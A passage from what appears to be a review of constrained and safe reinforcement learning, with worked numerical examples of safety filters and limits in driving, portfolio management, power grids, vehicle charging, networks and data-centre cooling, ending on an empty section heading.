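Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports a test with a real car, but with a human driver rather than a learned policy. The driver tried to race around an oval track while a learned filter corrected the driver's inputs. The filter slowed the car before turns and kept it on the track. In a simulation of one turn with the uncorrected inputs, the car left the track. Each correction took about 3 milliseconds to compute, fast enough for real driving. The test shows that such a filter can work on real hardware, but a learned policy might make different mistakes from a human driver.

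Zhou and colleagues, most of whom worked at the autonomous-vehicle company Nuro, also tested a variant of their method in simulation, using recorded data from thousands of miles of real driving. The variant had a 2% lower collision rate and 38% less harsh braking than Recovery RL alone. They then deployed the method on a fleet of real vehicles and report that its performance matched the simulation, but they give no figures for the fleet.

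Some of the best real-world evidence for drones in this literature comes from flights by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues in 2024, in which training with a safety filter improved the average return. Five flights per policy were enough to show that the approach works outside a simulator, but too few to establish a low failure rate.

### What the proofs leave out

Most proofs assume that the car knows where everything is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing separately and argue that redundant sensors make sensing practical to test. If two independent systems each miss a hazard once in about 30,000 hours, both miss it together about once in a billion hours, which is the target rate. On this basis, they estimate that 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough for testing. The argument depends on the two systems failing independently. If fog blinded both at once in one hour per million,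 the combined failure rate would be a thousand times the target.

*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) uses CARLA to simulate pedestrians hidden from all of a car's sensors by a parked truck. The pedestrians emerge at random times and cross at 1 m/s, and the car has to allow for them before they are visible. A shield based only on detected pedestrians would treat the road as clear while they are hidden.

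Other road users may also behave in ways the model excludes. The 40 m gap in the RSS example assumes that the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If it could brake at 10 m/s², the required gap would be 45 m. The CARLA crossing shield allows for pedestrians moving in a straight line at up to 2 m/s, but a child can run faster than that.

When an assumption fails, there may be no safe action left. Cano Córdoba's delay-tolerant shields occasionally reached states with no safe action because of rounding in the model. No collision followed, but the shield's behaviour in these states is undefined. In the car park, the car might need to brake to avoid one pedestrian and accelerate to avoid another. This never happened in his tests, where hard braking was usually safe because speeds were low.

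Stopping is not always a safe fallback on a road, because a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, however, a stationary car is safe by definition. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* could therefore use a filter that checks whether the car can still come to a safe stop, and this filter provably works. The paper also tested a learned filter, which reduced violations but had no such proof.

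### The price of caution

A designer can answer many of these objections by assuming worse conditions. The CARLA shields overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking, and they had no collisions despite the rounding errors. But their model assumed braking of only 2 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 100 m from 20 m/s, whereas braking at 8 m/s² gives 25 m.

Allowing for hidden pedestrians also means driving slowly. Suppose someone could step out 5 m ahead of a car that responds after 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s². To be able to stop in time, the car could pass the parked truck at no more than about 21 km/h, and it would have to slow down for every such truck, even if nobody was behind it.

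Cano Córdoba measured the effect of delay in a grid world where a robot collected treasure while avoiding a child. With no delay, the robot collected about 50 treasures in 2,000 steps, and the shield intervened 117 times. A three-step delay reduced the treasures collected to 30 and raised the number of interventions to 182. He warns that such caution can erode users' trust and doubts whether worst-case shields are viable for driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that overly defensive cars confuse human drivers and block traffic. Excessive caution can therefore create risks that a proof about the car's own collisions does not cover.

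Measurements can make some of this caution unnecessary. Feng and colleagues consider a train on a track with an unknown slope. A fixed shield has to assume the steepest possible descent everywhere. Their shield measures the slope's effect on acceleration and uses a known limit on how quickly that effect changes along the track. If the slope adds at most 0.5 m/s² at one point and this can change by at most 0.01 m/s² per metre, then 20 m further on it adds at most 0.7 m/s². The shield can then let the train brake later than a fixed shield would. A comparable limit is harder to find for other drivers, who can change their minds suddenly.

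## Trading and portfolio management

A fund manager can check some limits before placing an order. These include a ban on short sales (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price), a minimum proportion of bonds and a cap on concentration. Simple arithmetic on the proposed portfolio shows whether it complies, so a program can enforce these limits exactly. Whether the fund will lose more than 10% depends on future prices, so how reliably a program can enforce a limit on losses depends on the accuracy of its market model.

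### Correcting a proposed portfolio

Suppose that equities may make up at most 80% of a fund and bonds must make up at least 10%. The policy proposes 90% equities, 6% bonds and 4% commodities. Projection, which safety filters also use, picks the permitted portfolio with the smallest sum of squared changes. It cuts equities to 80% and splits the freed 10 points equally between the other two, which gives 11% bonds and 9% commodities. Clipping each share to its own limit and then rescaling would break the equity limit, because the clipped shares of 80%, 10% and 4% add up to 94%, and rescaling them to 100% raises equities to 85%.

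The corrected portfolio meets the limits at the time of the trade, but later price changes can push it past them. If equities rise by 10% and nothing else changes, their share grows from 80% to 81.5%. To stay within the 80% limit after such a rise, the fund would have to start with at most 78.4% in equities.

Projection can also slow learning through action aliasing, since a proposal of 86/8/6 becomes 80/11/9 as well.

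### Building the limits into the action space

Winkel, Strauß and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex Decomposition for Portfolio Allocation Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid corrections by giving the policy only permitted choices. They rewrite each maximum as a minimum for everything else, so "equities at most 80%" becomes "bonds and commodities together at least 20%". In the example, the method then divides the money into three parts:

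1. 10% goes to bonds.
2. 10% goes to bonds and commodities in any mix.
3. 80% goes anywhere.

The policy chooses the mix within each part, and the total meets both limits for any mix. A fourth part is needed only when the two minimums add up to more than 100%. For instance, if a fund must hold at least 70% technology shares and at least 60% American shares, at least 30% must be in American technology shares.

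Winkel and colleagues prove that the parts can produce every permitted portfolio, and that an optimal policy for choosing the parts is also optimal for the original problem. A standard algorithm such as PPO can then train the policy without a cost function or a Lagrange multiplier.

The method was trained in a simulator fitted to monthly prices from 2010 to 2020 and tested on 100 random pairs of limits for a portfolio of cash and 12 Nasdaq-100 stocks. In the simulator, it earned an average of 32.7% a year, compared with 30.5% for P3O, 29.2% for a Lagrangian method and 20.9% for random portfolios that met the limits. On real prices from 2021, it earned 55.2% and P3O earned 52.2%, but the confidence intervals overlap. All 100 tests used the same twelve months, so the intervals do not show how the ranking might change in another year.

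The construction handles at most two limits, and Winkel and colleagues expect it to become more complex with more overlapping groups. Projection can handle more than two limits, including ones that are not simple minimums for a group of assets, such as a concentration cap.

### Short sales during training

A policy that explores with normally distributed noise will sometimes propose negative holdings, which are short sales. If its average holding of a share is 10% of the fund with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about 16% of its proposals will be negative. In *Optimal portfolio and consumption under no-shorting constraints*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply the ban on short selling only to the average holding, so individual training actions can go short. After training, they remove the noise and use the average, which complies. The method doesn't guarantee compliance during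 training, so a learner trading a real account would make short sales. Cutting the distribution off at zero would prevent them from the start, but the calculations become difficult with several correlated assets.

They find the best non-negative average for all assets together instead of setting negative holdings to zero, which can leave the other holdings too large. In an invented example, two shares have equal risk and a correlation of 0.8, and the first has twice the expected excess return of the second. On a suitable scale, the best unrestricted portfolio holds 1.67 units of the first share and shorts 0.83 units of the second as a hedge. Setting the short position to zero leaves 1.67 units of the first share unhedged, whereas the best portfolio without short sales holds only 1 unit.

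*Dynamic mean-variance portfolio selection with no-shorting constraints and unknown investment opportunity sets* (2026) restricts the average in the same way for markets whose conditions change over time. Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Continuous-Time Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection Reinforcement Learning Problems for a Markov Regime-Switching System*, extend the approach to markets that switch at random between regimes, such as rising and falling prices. They prove that, with the right amount of exploration noise, the average of the best noisy policy equals the best policy without short sales. These optimality results depend on the assumed price models, but the ban on short sales holds even if the model is wrong, because the deployed holdings are still non-negative.

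### A mandate that changes with the market

An investment mandate is an agreement between a fund manager and a client on which assets the fund may hold and in what proportions. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a November 2026 conference, tests whether a policy can learn to follow a mandate without a filter. The portfolio consists of ten exchange-traded funds: five for equities, three for bonds, one for gold and one for silver. A statistical model uses eight measures of market stress to label each day as bull, bear or crisis, and the label determines the mandate's limits.

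| Rule | Bull | Bear | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | At most 0.35 | At most 0.28 | At most 0.40 |
| Equities | 40–80% | 15–50% | 0–30% |
| Bonds | 10–40% | 25–60% | 30–100% |
| Commodities | No minimum | At least 5% | At least 15% |

These are six rules, counting each minimum and maximum separately. Concentration is the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.1 for ten equal holdings and 1 for a single holding. No fixed portfolio can satisfy the mandate in all three regimes, because equities must be at least 40% in a bull market and at most 30% in a crisis.

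The method adds a compliance term to PPO's training objective. In each state, it samples eight portfolios from the current policy and gives each a score that approaches 1 as the portfolio satisfies all the rules. The term penalises a low average score. Computing the term requires no market model, since the rules depend only on the holdings and the regime label. Yıldız and colleagues also stop the term from reducing the policy's exploration noise, because less noise would be an easy way to improve the score.

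They trained five policies per method on data from 2005 to 2020 and tested them on data from 2021 to May 2026. For the learned policies, the table gives the average over each method's five. The return covers the whole test period, and the maximum drawdown is the largest fall from an earlier peak.

| Portfolio | Days with a violation | Return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
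| PPO | 96.2% | 115.7% | 0.76 | 32.2% |
| PPO that observes the regime | 97.9% | 92.2% | 0.69 | 29.4% |
| PPO with a violation penalty | 33.4% | 58.7% | 0.74 | 22.9% |
| PPO with the compliance term | 4.8% | 39.8% | 0.60 | 25.4% |
| Equal weights | 7.2% | 69.5% | 0.88 | 20.2% |
| Equal weights, corrected daily | 0% | 58.1% | 0.80 | 21.1% |

An unconstrained policy given the market regime as an input still held 55% equities in bull markets and 68% in crises, the opposite of what the mandate requires. The compliance term reduced violations to about 65 of roughly 1,350 test days. However, the main comparison uses only one weight for the violation penalty, while the new method's violation rate ranged from 22.9% to 4.8% depending on its own weight, so a heavier penalty might have narrowed the gap.

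The remaining violations were most common during crises, when the policy broke a rule on about a quarter of days, and just after regime changes. Yıldız and colleagues attribute part of this to delay in the regime detector. But a late label alone should not cause a violation, because the same label selects the rules and is included in the policy's input. The policy also receives the previous five days of data, which may make it slow to react.

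In an earlier version of the mandate, the permitted ranges for different regimes overlapped, so one portfolio could comply in every regime. As a result, the policies barely changed their holdings when the regime changed. A client who wants the fund to reduce equities in a crisis has to set limits that require it.

Making the limits on holdings depend on the market label also reintroduces some market risk. If the detector mistakes a crisis for a bull market, a fund with 80% in equities complies with that day's limits, even though they are meant to prevent such exposure in a crisis.

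### Learned compliance or a simple correction

The two equal-weight portfolios in the table involve no learning. Equal weights put 50% in equities, 30% in bonds and 20% in commodities, which satisfies both the bull and the bear limits, so the unprojected portfolio broke the mandate only on the 97 crisis days. Projecting the weights onto the limits for each day's regime removed those violations, and the projected portfolio still earned 18 percentage points more than the policy with the compliance term.

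High returns do not excuse a breach of a mandate, so a manager could hardly accept a breach on one day in every 20. Yıldız and colleagues call a run-time shield "non-negotiable" in production. They argue for training the policy to comply as well, because a shield would constantly have to distort the proposals of an unconstrained policy. Their policy's median violation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 20 for the unconstrained policies, so a shield would have less to change.

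This argument is plausible, and simulated drones also flew better when they trained with their safety filter than when it was added afterwards. But none of the learned policies in the mandate study ran with a shield, so the study does not show that combining learned compliance with a shield would beat corrected equal weights, or even an ordinary policy with a shield.

The returns are weaker evidence than the violation rates. Over a 5.3-year test, the standard error of a single Sharpe ratio is about 0.4. Comparing portfolios over the same days removes some of this uncertainty, but a difference between ratios of 0.60 and 0.80 could still be due to chance. The tests also left out trading costs. On this evidence, a manager should start with the simple correction and use a learned policy only if it earns more under the same correction.

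### Limits on losses

A filter that limits losses has to forecast them. *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Orra, Choudhary and Thakur, 2026) uses a control barrier function to limit drawdown. The filter estimates a poor return for each stock, equal to its recent average return minus a multiple of its recent standard deviation. It then changes the proposed trades if such returns would use up too much of the remaining distance to the drawdown limit.

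Suppose a fund has fallen from a peak of 100 to 92 and has a drawdown limit of 10%. It can lose 2 more points, and the filter allows at most half of that loss in one day, so the fund's value must not fall below 91 that day. If the filter's forecast for a poor day is a 2% loss on equities and no loss on cash, the fund may hold about 54% in equities. If equities then fall by 5%, the fund drops to 89.5. It breaks the limit even though the filter's calculation was correct, because its forecast underestimated the loss.

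Orra and colleagues' method earned more than ordinary PPO in backtests on past prices in all four markets tested. Its maximum drawdown was smaller than PPO's in the United Kingdom and India but larger in the United States (18.0% against 16.2%) and Taiwan (28.4% against 26.5%). The policy also learned by imitating five trading strategies, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the filter.

Other work discourages losses by penalising them. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the squared drawdown from the reward, so the penalty for a 20% drawdown is four times that for a 10% drawdown. *FR-LUX* (2025) can penalise both drawdown and conditional value at risk (CVaR). Neither penalty guarantees that losses stay below a chosen level.

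### A hard limit on CVaR

Hu, Pesenti and Shi (2026), in *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints*, limit the CVaR of the loss at the end of the investment period. They use Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula with two nested searches. For each trial multiplier and threshold, a standard solver finds the best strategy without a limit. The inner search then adjusts the threshold, and the outer search adjusts the multiplier.

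The resulting strategies provably converge to the optimum if some strategy keeps CVaR strictly below its limit and the objective satisfies certain convexity conditions. The proof covers markets in which the investor cannot hedge every risk, but it assumes the model of price movements is correct.

When the limit affects the best strategy, the investor cuts risky holdings after early losses because there is less room for further losses. After early gains, the investor can absorb larger losses, so they keep their risky holdings and may even increase them near the end. A fixed rule to hold fewer equities would give up some of the gains from taking that extra risk.

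Whether a portfolio meets a loss limit depends heavily on the volatility assumed in the model. In the training data of Yıldız and colleagues, equities had an annual volatility of 9.4% in bull markets, 18.1% in bear markets and 44.4% in crises. If a fund holds half its money in equities and half in cash, and its returns are normally distributed with an average of zero, its average loss in the worst 5% of months is 2.8% in bull markets, 5.4% in bear markets and 13.2% in crises. The same holdings therefore meet a 3% limit on this loss in bull markets but break it in bear markets and crises.

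Gelissen and Yuan (2026), in *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how errors in a simulated market affect a policy trained in it. Their policy meets its limits on holdings by construction, but CVaR enters only as a penalty in the reward. For one type of modelling error, their bound on the distance between the simulated and true return distributions grows like ε to the power 1/(2d − 1), where ε is the error in the estimated parameters and d is the number of assets. With the seven assets in their experiment, halving the bound requires parameter estimates about 8,000 times as accurate. The actual distance may shrink much faster, but the theorem gives little assurance about a model estimated from a realistic amount of data.

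### Average limits and learned costs

An augmented Lagrangian can also enforce a risk limit during training. Enkhsaikhan and Jo apply this method to portfolio allocation in a 2025 paper, which Yıldız and colleagues describe as the closest earlier work in constrained reinforcement learning. They object that such methods limit only an average. This objection is decisive for a mandate that applies every day, but less so for a budget that runs over a year.

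The constraint cost of a holding can be uncertain even when the holding itself is known. ESG investors care about a company's environmental, social and governance record, which rating agencies measure in conflicting ways. *Beyond ESG Scores* (Li, Ke and Cao, 2026) instead trains a network on dated evidence, such as incidents at a company and problems among its peers. The network estimates separate costs for buying into a troubled company, keeping its shares and being exposed to trouble that spreads from similar companies. Each cost has a limit on its daily average.

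The ten methods were trained on data for 30 American stocks from 2021 to 2022 and tested on 2024. Each method's highest daily cost was between 1.74 and 2.36 times the budget. The average limits may still have held, but the cost on a single day can be well above them. The new treatment of costs reduced CRPO's highest ratio of daily cost to budget from 1.80 to 1.74. With PPO, the ratio was 2.05, compared with 1.81 for an ordinary Lagrangian method.

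### What a backtest can show

A market has only one history, and its behaviour changes, whereas a robot can repeat a task thousands of times under similar conditions. For each regime, Yıldız and colleagues calculated the allocation within the mandate's limits that had the best Sharpe ratio in the training data. These allocations returned 31.0% on the test data, compared with 58.1% for corrected equal weights, so the patterns in the training data had evidently not lasted.

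Good results over a short period are also imprecise. The policies of Gelissen and Yuan had a combined Sharpe ratio of 2.31 over 22 monthly periods. If the monthly returns were independent and normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.7 to 3.9. Allowing for any selection among strategies before the final test would widen it further.

The choice of stocks can also inflate backtest results. Winkel and colleagues used companies that had been in the Nasdaq-100 since at least January 2010, which excludes those that dropped out of the index. This probably raised the returns of every method, including the random portfolios, so it affects the size of the returns more than the ranking of the methods.

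Evidence about rare losses is even harder to collect. If each run is a month of trading, it takes 25 years to collect the roughly 300 failure-free runs needed to show a failure rate below 1%, and neither the policy nor the market may change during that time. Tangri and Calliess give the example of an investor who wants to limit the probability of a margin call, a lender's demand for more collateral. A five-year backtest without a margin call is weak evidence that this probability is below 1% per month, because at 1% the investor would still have about a 55% chance of avoiding one for five years.

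### Checks that the law requires

Brokers and trading firms already have to run checks outside the learner. In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers and dealers with direct market access to have systems that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, fall outside set price or size ranges, or appear to be duplicates. These checks must generally remain under the broker or dealer's direct and exclusive control.

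In the European Union, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets similar duties for firms that trade by algorithm. They must check the price, value and volume of each order before it reaches the market, and limit the number of messages their systems send. They also need a kill function to cancel all their outstanding orders in an emergency.

These checks work like a post-shield that rejects an order without choosing a replacement. They stay in place when the firm retrains its policy, and they make no exception for orders with a higher expected profit. Most of them test facts that the firm knows before the trade, and they do not limit how much the fund will lose on a position it was allowed to buy. The thresholds on total exposure matter as well, because 100 orders of $1 million can each pass a limit on individual orders and together create a position of $100 million.

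The learner needs feedback on rejected trades. If it treats a rejected sale as completed, it will base its next decision on the wrong portfolio.

### Collecting tax debts

One of the earliest deployments of constrained reinforcement learning in finance was in debt collection rather than trading. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe et al., 2010) describes a system for the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance that used past cases to recommend the next collection step for each debtor. The system treated the problem as a constrained Markov decision process because staff and other resources were limited.

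An average limit suits a tax office planning visits much better than it suits a fund. Suppose the office has 10,000 open cases, each with an independent 5% chance of needing a visit. The expected number of visits is 500, with a standard deviation of only 22, so the office can plan its staffing around the average. A fund cannot spread its risk this way, because one market crash affects all its holdings on the same day.

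## Power grids, charging, data centres and networks

Power grids, charging stations, cooling plants and data networks each have many users drawing on one resource, a capacity limit that applies at every moment, and budgets and deadlines that run over hours. Planning around average demand is not enough, because demand from many users can rise together. On a hot evening, for example, thousands of households switch on their air conditioning at once, and the power line has to carry the total.

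### A charging deadline

Ten cars plug in at the same time behind a 50 kW connection. Each needs 20 kWh before it leaves four hours later. The connection can deliver exactly the required total of 200 kWh in that time, so charging every car at 5 kW throughout just meets the deadline.

Suppose electricity gets cheaper later and the policy proposes to wait for an hour. A filter that checks only capacity accepts this, since a load of zero is below the 50 kW limit. But the cars would then need 200 kWh in three hours, or 66.7 kW, and no permitted action could meet the deadline. A safety layer that checks only one step ahead fails in the same way when it lets a car drive too close to an obstacle to stop in time.

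The safe set therefore has to include the deadline. If all the cars leave together, a state is safe when

energy still needed ≤ connection capacity × hours left.

If the cars need 200 kWh within four hours, a 50 kW connection must run at full power throughout. A 60 kW connection can deliver at most 180 kWh in the last three hours, so the cars must receive at least 20 kWh in the first. The filter therefore enforces a minimum average load of 20 kW in that hour, as well as the 60 kW maximum.

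If five of the cars leave after two hours, the condition has to hold for each departure time, counting only the cars that leave by then. On the 50 kW connection, those five cars need all the power for the first two hours, and equal sharing would give them only 10 kWh each. Each charger's rating also matters, because a 7 kW charger could deliver only 14 kWh in two hours even if every other bay were empty.

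An eleventh car with the same needs would raise the total to 220 kWh, more than the 50 kW connection can deliver in four hours. The operator has to turn it away or promise less energy at the start.

Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, express the charging deadline as a minimum charge at a stated time. But they also describe drivers' satisfaction as an inherently soft constraint, where the aim is to get close to the target, and their example reward subtracts the gap between the actual and target charge. A car that leaves short of its target with 18 kWh then lowers the reward very little, which may be fine for a commuter but not for someone who needs the full charge to get home.

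### What a power grid has to satisfy

Three constraints recur in the grid problems that Su and colleagues describe:

- **Power balance:** at each node, generation minus consumption must equal the power that flows out through the lines.
- **Voltage:** in distribution networks, the voltage at each node should stay between 95% and 105% of its nominal value.
- **Line loading:** the power through each line must stay within its rating.

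The agent sets the output of generators and batteries, and physics determines the resulting voltages and power flows. Keeping the outputs within their bounds is therefore easy, but keeping the voltages and flows within their limits is hard because the equations for alternating current are nonlinear. Dispatchers often use a linear approximation called DC power flow. This approximation leaves out voltage magnitudes, so a filter based on it can limit line loading but not voltage.

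Another linear approximation covers voltage in tree-shaped distribution networks. For a house at the end of a single line, it gives

V = V₀ + 2(rp + xq),

where V and V₀ are the squared voltages at the house and the substation, and r and x are the resistance and reactance of the line. The house feeds in active power p and reactive power q. Reactive power does no useful work, but an inverter can use it to raise or lower the voltage. All quantities are fractions of a reference value.

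Suppose that r and x are both 0.05, V₀ is 1, and rooftop solar panels feed in p = 1.2. Then the squared voltage V is 1.12, so the voltage is about 1.058, above the limit of 1.05. Absorbing reactive power of 0.175 would bring it down to the limit. But the inverter must also keep p² + q² within the square of its rating, and if the rating is 1.2, full active output uses all of it. The inverter therefore has to cut its active power to about 1.19 and absorb about 0.16 of reactive power. Both limits are then binding, so the safety-layer formula for a single constraint would not give this answer.

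### Hard and soft limits in grid studies

Su and colleagues say that most grid constraints must hold at every instant. They say projection, shielding, safety layers and Lyapunov methods can enforce hard limits, but class Lagrangian methods, logarithmic barriers and Gaussian processes as soft. A Lyapunov method restricts the controller so that an energy-like function of the state keeps falling, which returns the system to equilibrium after a disturbance.

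Their tables label each study by type of limit. The counts below cover five of the applications. Economic dispatch means choosing each generator's output to meet demand at the lowest cost.

| Application | Studies | Hard limit at every step | Soft limit on a total or average | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 17 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Stability control | 16 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Economic dispatch | 20 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
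| Building energy | 14 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Vehicle charging | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Almost half of these studies (36 of 75) use cumulative limits, which are weaker than most grid constraints require. Su and colleagues explain that cumulative limits are simpler to handle and can suit planning and storage, where brief deviations do little harm.

The labels describe a method's design. The tables do not record how often each controller broke its limits in tests, or how its cost compared with a conventional optimiser's. Su and colleagues credit one decentralised controller for distribution grids with a guaranteed 100% safety rate because it projects every action onto the physical limits. They also warn that errors in the network model can cause violations even with such methods.

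The "projection" class includes both CPO and PCPO, which limit only average cost, and methods that correct each action. The review's voltage table labels its CPO study as soft. A designer who needs every voltage within range should use a method that corrects each action.

### How an average limit can overload a line

Suppose a line rated at 100 MW carries 80 MW for 23 hours and 140 MW for one hour. Its average load is 82.5 MW, below its rating, but the line may disconnect during the overloaded hour and push its load onto neighbouring lines. Counting only the excess over 100 MW is better, but that excess averages 1.7 MW over the day, so a limit of 2 MW on the average would still allow this schedule.

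Adding up violations across a network also hides how severe the worst one is. One voltage-control study in the review sums how far each voltage falls outside the 5% band. A single node at 1.12 per unit scores 0.07, the same as seven nodes at 1.06, although the higher voltage may be much more likely to damage equipment.

Su and colleagues note that some lines may exceed their limits temporarily, and that a cumulative constraint can represent this. If a line's limit is based on heat, a designer could instead add the line's temperature to the state and constrain that temperature at every step. The controller could then use the spare capacity of a cool line without overheating a hot one.

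### Routing and network slices

A data link stays connected when too much traffic arrives. Packets wait in a queue, and if the queue overflows, the sender can retransmit the lost ones. Su and colleagues give network throughput as an example of a quantity that suits a cumulative limit. Delay, however, rises steeply as the link nears capacity. In the simplest queueing model, the average delay is s/(1 − u), where s is the time to transmit a packet and u is the share of the link's capacity in use.

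Bista uses traffic engineering in software-defined wide-area networks, where a central controller chooses the routes, as a running example. Suppose the controller must send traffic equal to 120% of one link's capacity over two identical links. With 60% on each, the average delay is 2.5s. With 95% on one and 25% on the other, the average load is still 60%, but the average delay rises to about 16s. Any limit on average load that allows one of these routings would also allow the other.

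*Network slicing* divides one physical network into several virtual ones, each with its own service limits. Suppose a slice for emergency services carries 1 Gbit/s in packets of 12,000 bits, and the average delay must stay below 0.01 milliseconds. In the same model, the slice needs 2.2 Gbit/s of capacity. If an accident doubles its traffic and the controller does not react, the delay rises to 0.06 milliseconds. An agent trained only on ordinary days may never have needed to take capacity from the other slices.

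### Sharing a limit by price

A Lagrange multiplier can also serve as a price for shared capacity. Each agent chooses how much to use at that price, and the operator needs to know only their total use.

Suppose five of the ten drivers are in a hurry. Each of them values the first kilowatt at 20 cents per kWh, and the value falls by 2 cents with each further kilowatt. For the other five, the value starts at 10 cents and falls at the same rate. At a price of zero, the cars would draw 10 kW and 5 kW each, or 75 kW in total. At 5 cents, they draw 7.5 kW and 2.5 kW each, or 50 kW in total. The drivers in a hurry get more power, and nobody has to tell the operator how urgent a trip is.

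The operator can find this price by raising it while demand is too high. If the price rises by 0.1 cents for each excess kilowatt, demand falls from 75 kW to 62.5 kW and then to 56.25 kW. If the cars drew this power during the search, they would overload the connection in every round. The operator should settle the price using the cars' proposed demands before any power flows, or install a device that limits the total.

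Demand also has to respond gradually to price. If all ten cars charged at 11 kW below the same price and not at all above it, total demand would jump between 110 kW and zero, just as the delivery robot switched between fast and slow trips.

### Several learners and one limit

Actions that are safe separately can be unsafe together. If a connection with a 50 kW limit is already carrying 40 kW, two chargers may each detect 10 kW of spare capacity and each add 10 kW, which takes the load to 60 kW.

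Giving each charger a fixed share of 5 kW prevents this without any communication, but leaves half the connection unused when half the bays are empty. A central filter that receives every request before approving any can use the full 50 kW, but it depends on one computer and its communication links, an arrangement Su and colleagues consider impractical for large grids. A station could combine the two by having each charger return to its fixed share whenever it loses contact with the filter.

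Kushwaha and colleagues name multi-agent constrained policy optimization (MACPO) as one of the main algorithms for teams of learners. It extends CPO and also constrains expected costs. Such constraints do not control how often the learners draw power at the same time. Suppose each of the ten cars draws 10 kW half the time and nothing otherwise, so the average total load is 50 kW. If the cars act independently, the load exceeds 50 kW about 38% of the time. If they all charge during the same cheap hours, the load reaches 100 kW half the time, although each car's average is unchanged.

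A shield on the joint action can keep the load within the limit at every moment if its model is complete, but the model quickly becomes too large as cars are added. If it records each battery's charge in ten levels, ten cars have 10 billion combinations. For charging, the energy condition above avoids this because it needs only a few sums, but many other problems have no condition that is so simple to check. If some users belong to another operator, the shield also has to allow for whatever they might draw.

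### Cooling on real equipment

Su and colleagues regard individual buildings as good testbeds because a failure there poses less risk than one on the grid. Some of the best evidence from real equipment therefore comes from cooling. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google moved from a system that recommended settings to one that applied them directly. ITOps Times reported that the newer system had eight safety mechanisms, including uncertainty estimates, two-layer verification and automatic failover.

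*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it was not predictive control. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives some evidence that the system did use reinforcement learning. The paper, by a team from DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane, describes its own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. The team tested the algorithm on the chiller plants of a university and of a complex with shops, flats and a clinic, where it ran every five minutes.

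1. It generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that met all 59 limits on the actions themselves.
2. A group of neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 limits for sensor readings, such as temperatures.
3. It discarded any combination whose predicted reading, plus a margin for disagreement among the networks, broke a limit.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty, and sometimes explored another.
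5. The building's own control system checked the choice again and could change it.

If a temperature limit is 8°C, for example, a prediction of 7.6°C passes with a margin of 0.3°C but fails with a margin of 0.5°C.

The method could enforce the 59 action limits exactly, but it could meet the 24 sensor limits only as far as its predictions were accurate. In practice, it met the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller it replaced. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. At times the action limits contradicted each other, leaving no permitted action, so the engineers had to work out with the building managers which limits were necessary.

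The old controller had kept many settings constant, so networks trained on its historical data could predict well without using those settings. Such a network predicts the same temperature for every action, so its predictions cannot distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. Luo and colleagues therefore tested whether the predictions responded to each setting as engineers expected. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) builds a similar constraint into its model, which can never predict that more coolant flow reduces cooling power.

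The new and old controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. After adjusting for weather and load, Luo and colleagues found that the new controller reduced energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment ran close to capacity and the controller had fewer options.

#### A production data centre

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on operating records and used it to control the air-cooling units in a commercial data centre. In 2,000 hours of experiments, it saved 14% to 21% of the cooling energy without breaking any safety or operating limit.

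Much of the potential saving comes from the fans, whose power grows with the cube of their speed. Two fans at half speed move roughly as much air as one at full speed and use a quarter of the power. This may partly explain why Google's operators learned from their system to spread the cooling load over more equipment.

Zhan and colleagues include the temperature limits in the reward as penalties. For each sensor in the aisles that supply cold air, the penalty is proportional to ln(1 + exp(T − ρ)), where T is the temperature and ρ the limit. This expression is 0.31 one degree below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 1.31 one degree above it. The penalty therefore encourages the policy to keep temperatures away from the limit, but does not make violations impossible. Even 2,000 hours without a violation would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one every four weeks, if violations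 occurred independently at a constant rate.

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, reports that correcting actions after the policy has chosen them, combined with pretraining by imitation, led to far fewer temperature violations than shaping the reward. It also notes that learned controllers have performed worse in the field when conditions changed. Replacing a data centre's servers changes the problem the policy was trained on, so a run-time check remains useful after a good trial.

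#### Power plants

Su and colleagues also describe DeepThermal, a system that used a Lagrangian method to learn combustion control from one to two years of records. It ran in four large coal-fired power plants in China, with data from more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables. In tests lasting 60 to 90 minutes, the largest rise in combustion efficiency was 0.31% to 0.52%, depending on the load. Each rise was measured from the start of the test, so this is weaker evidence than Luo and colleagues' comparison of alternating days.

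### Compared with model predictive control

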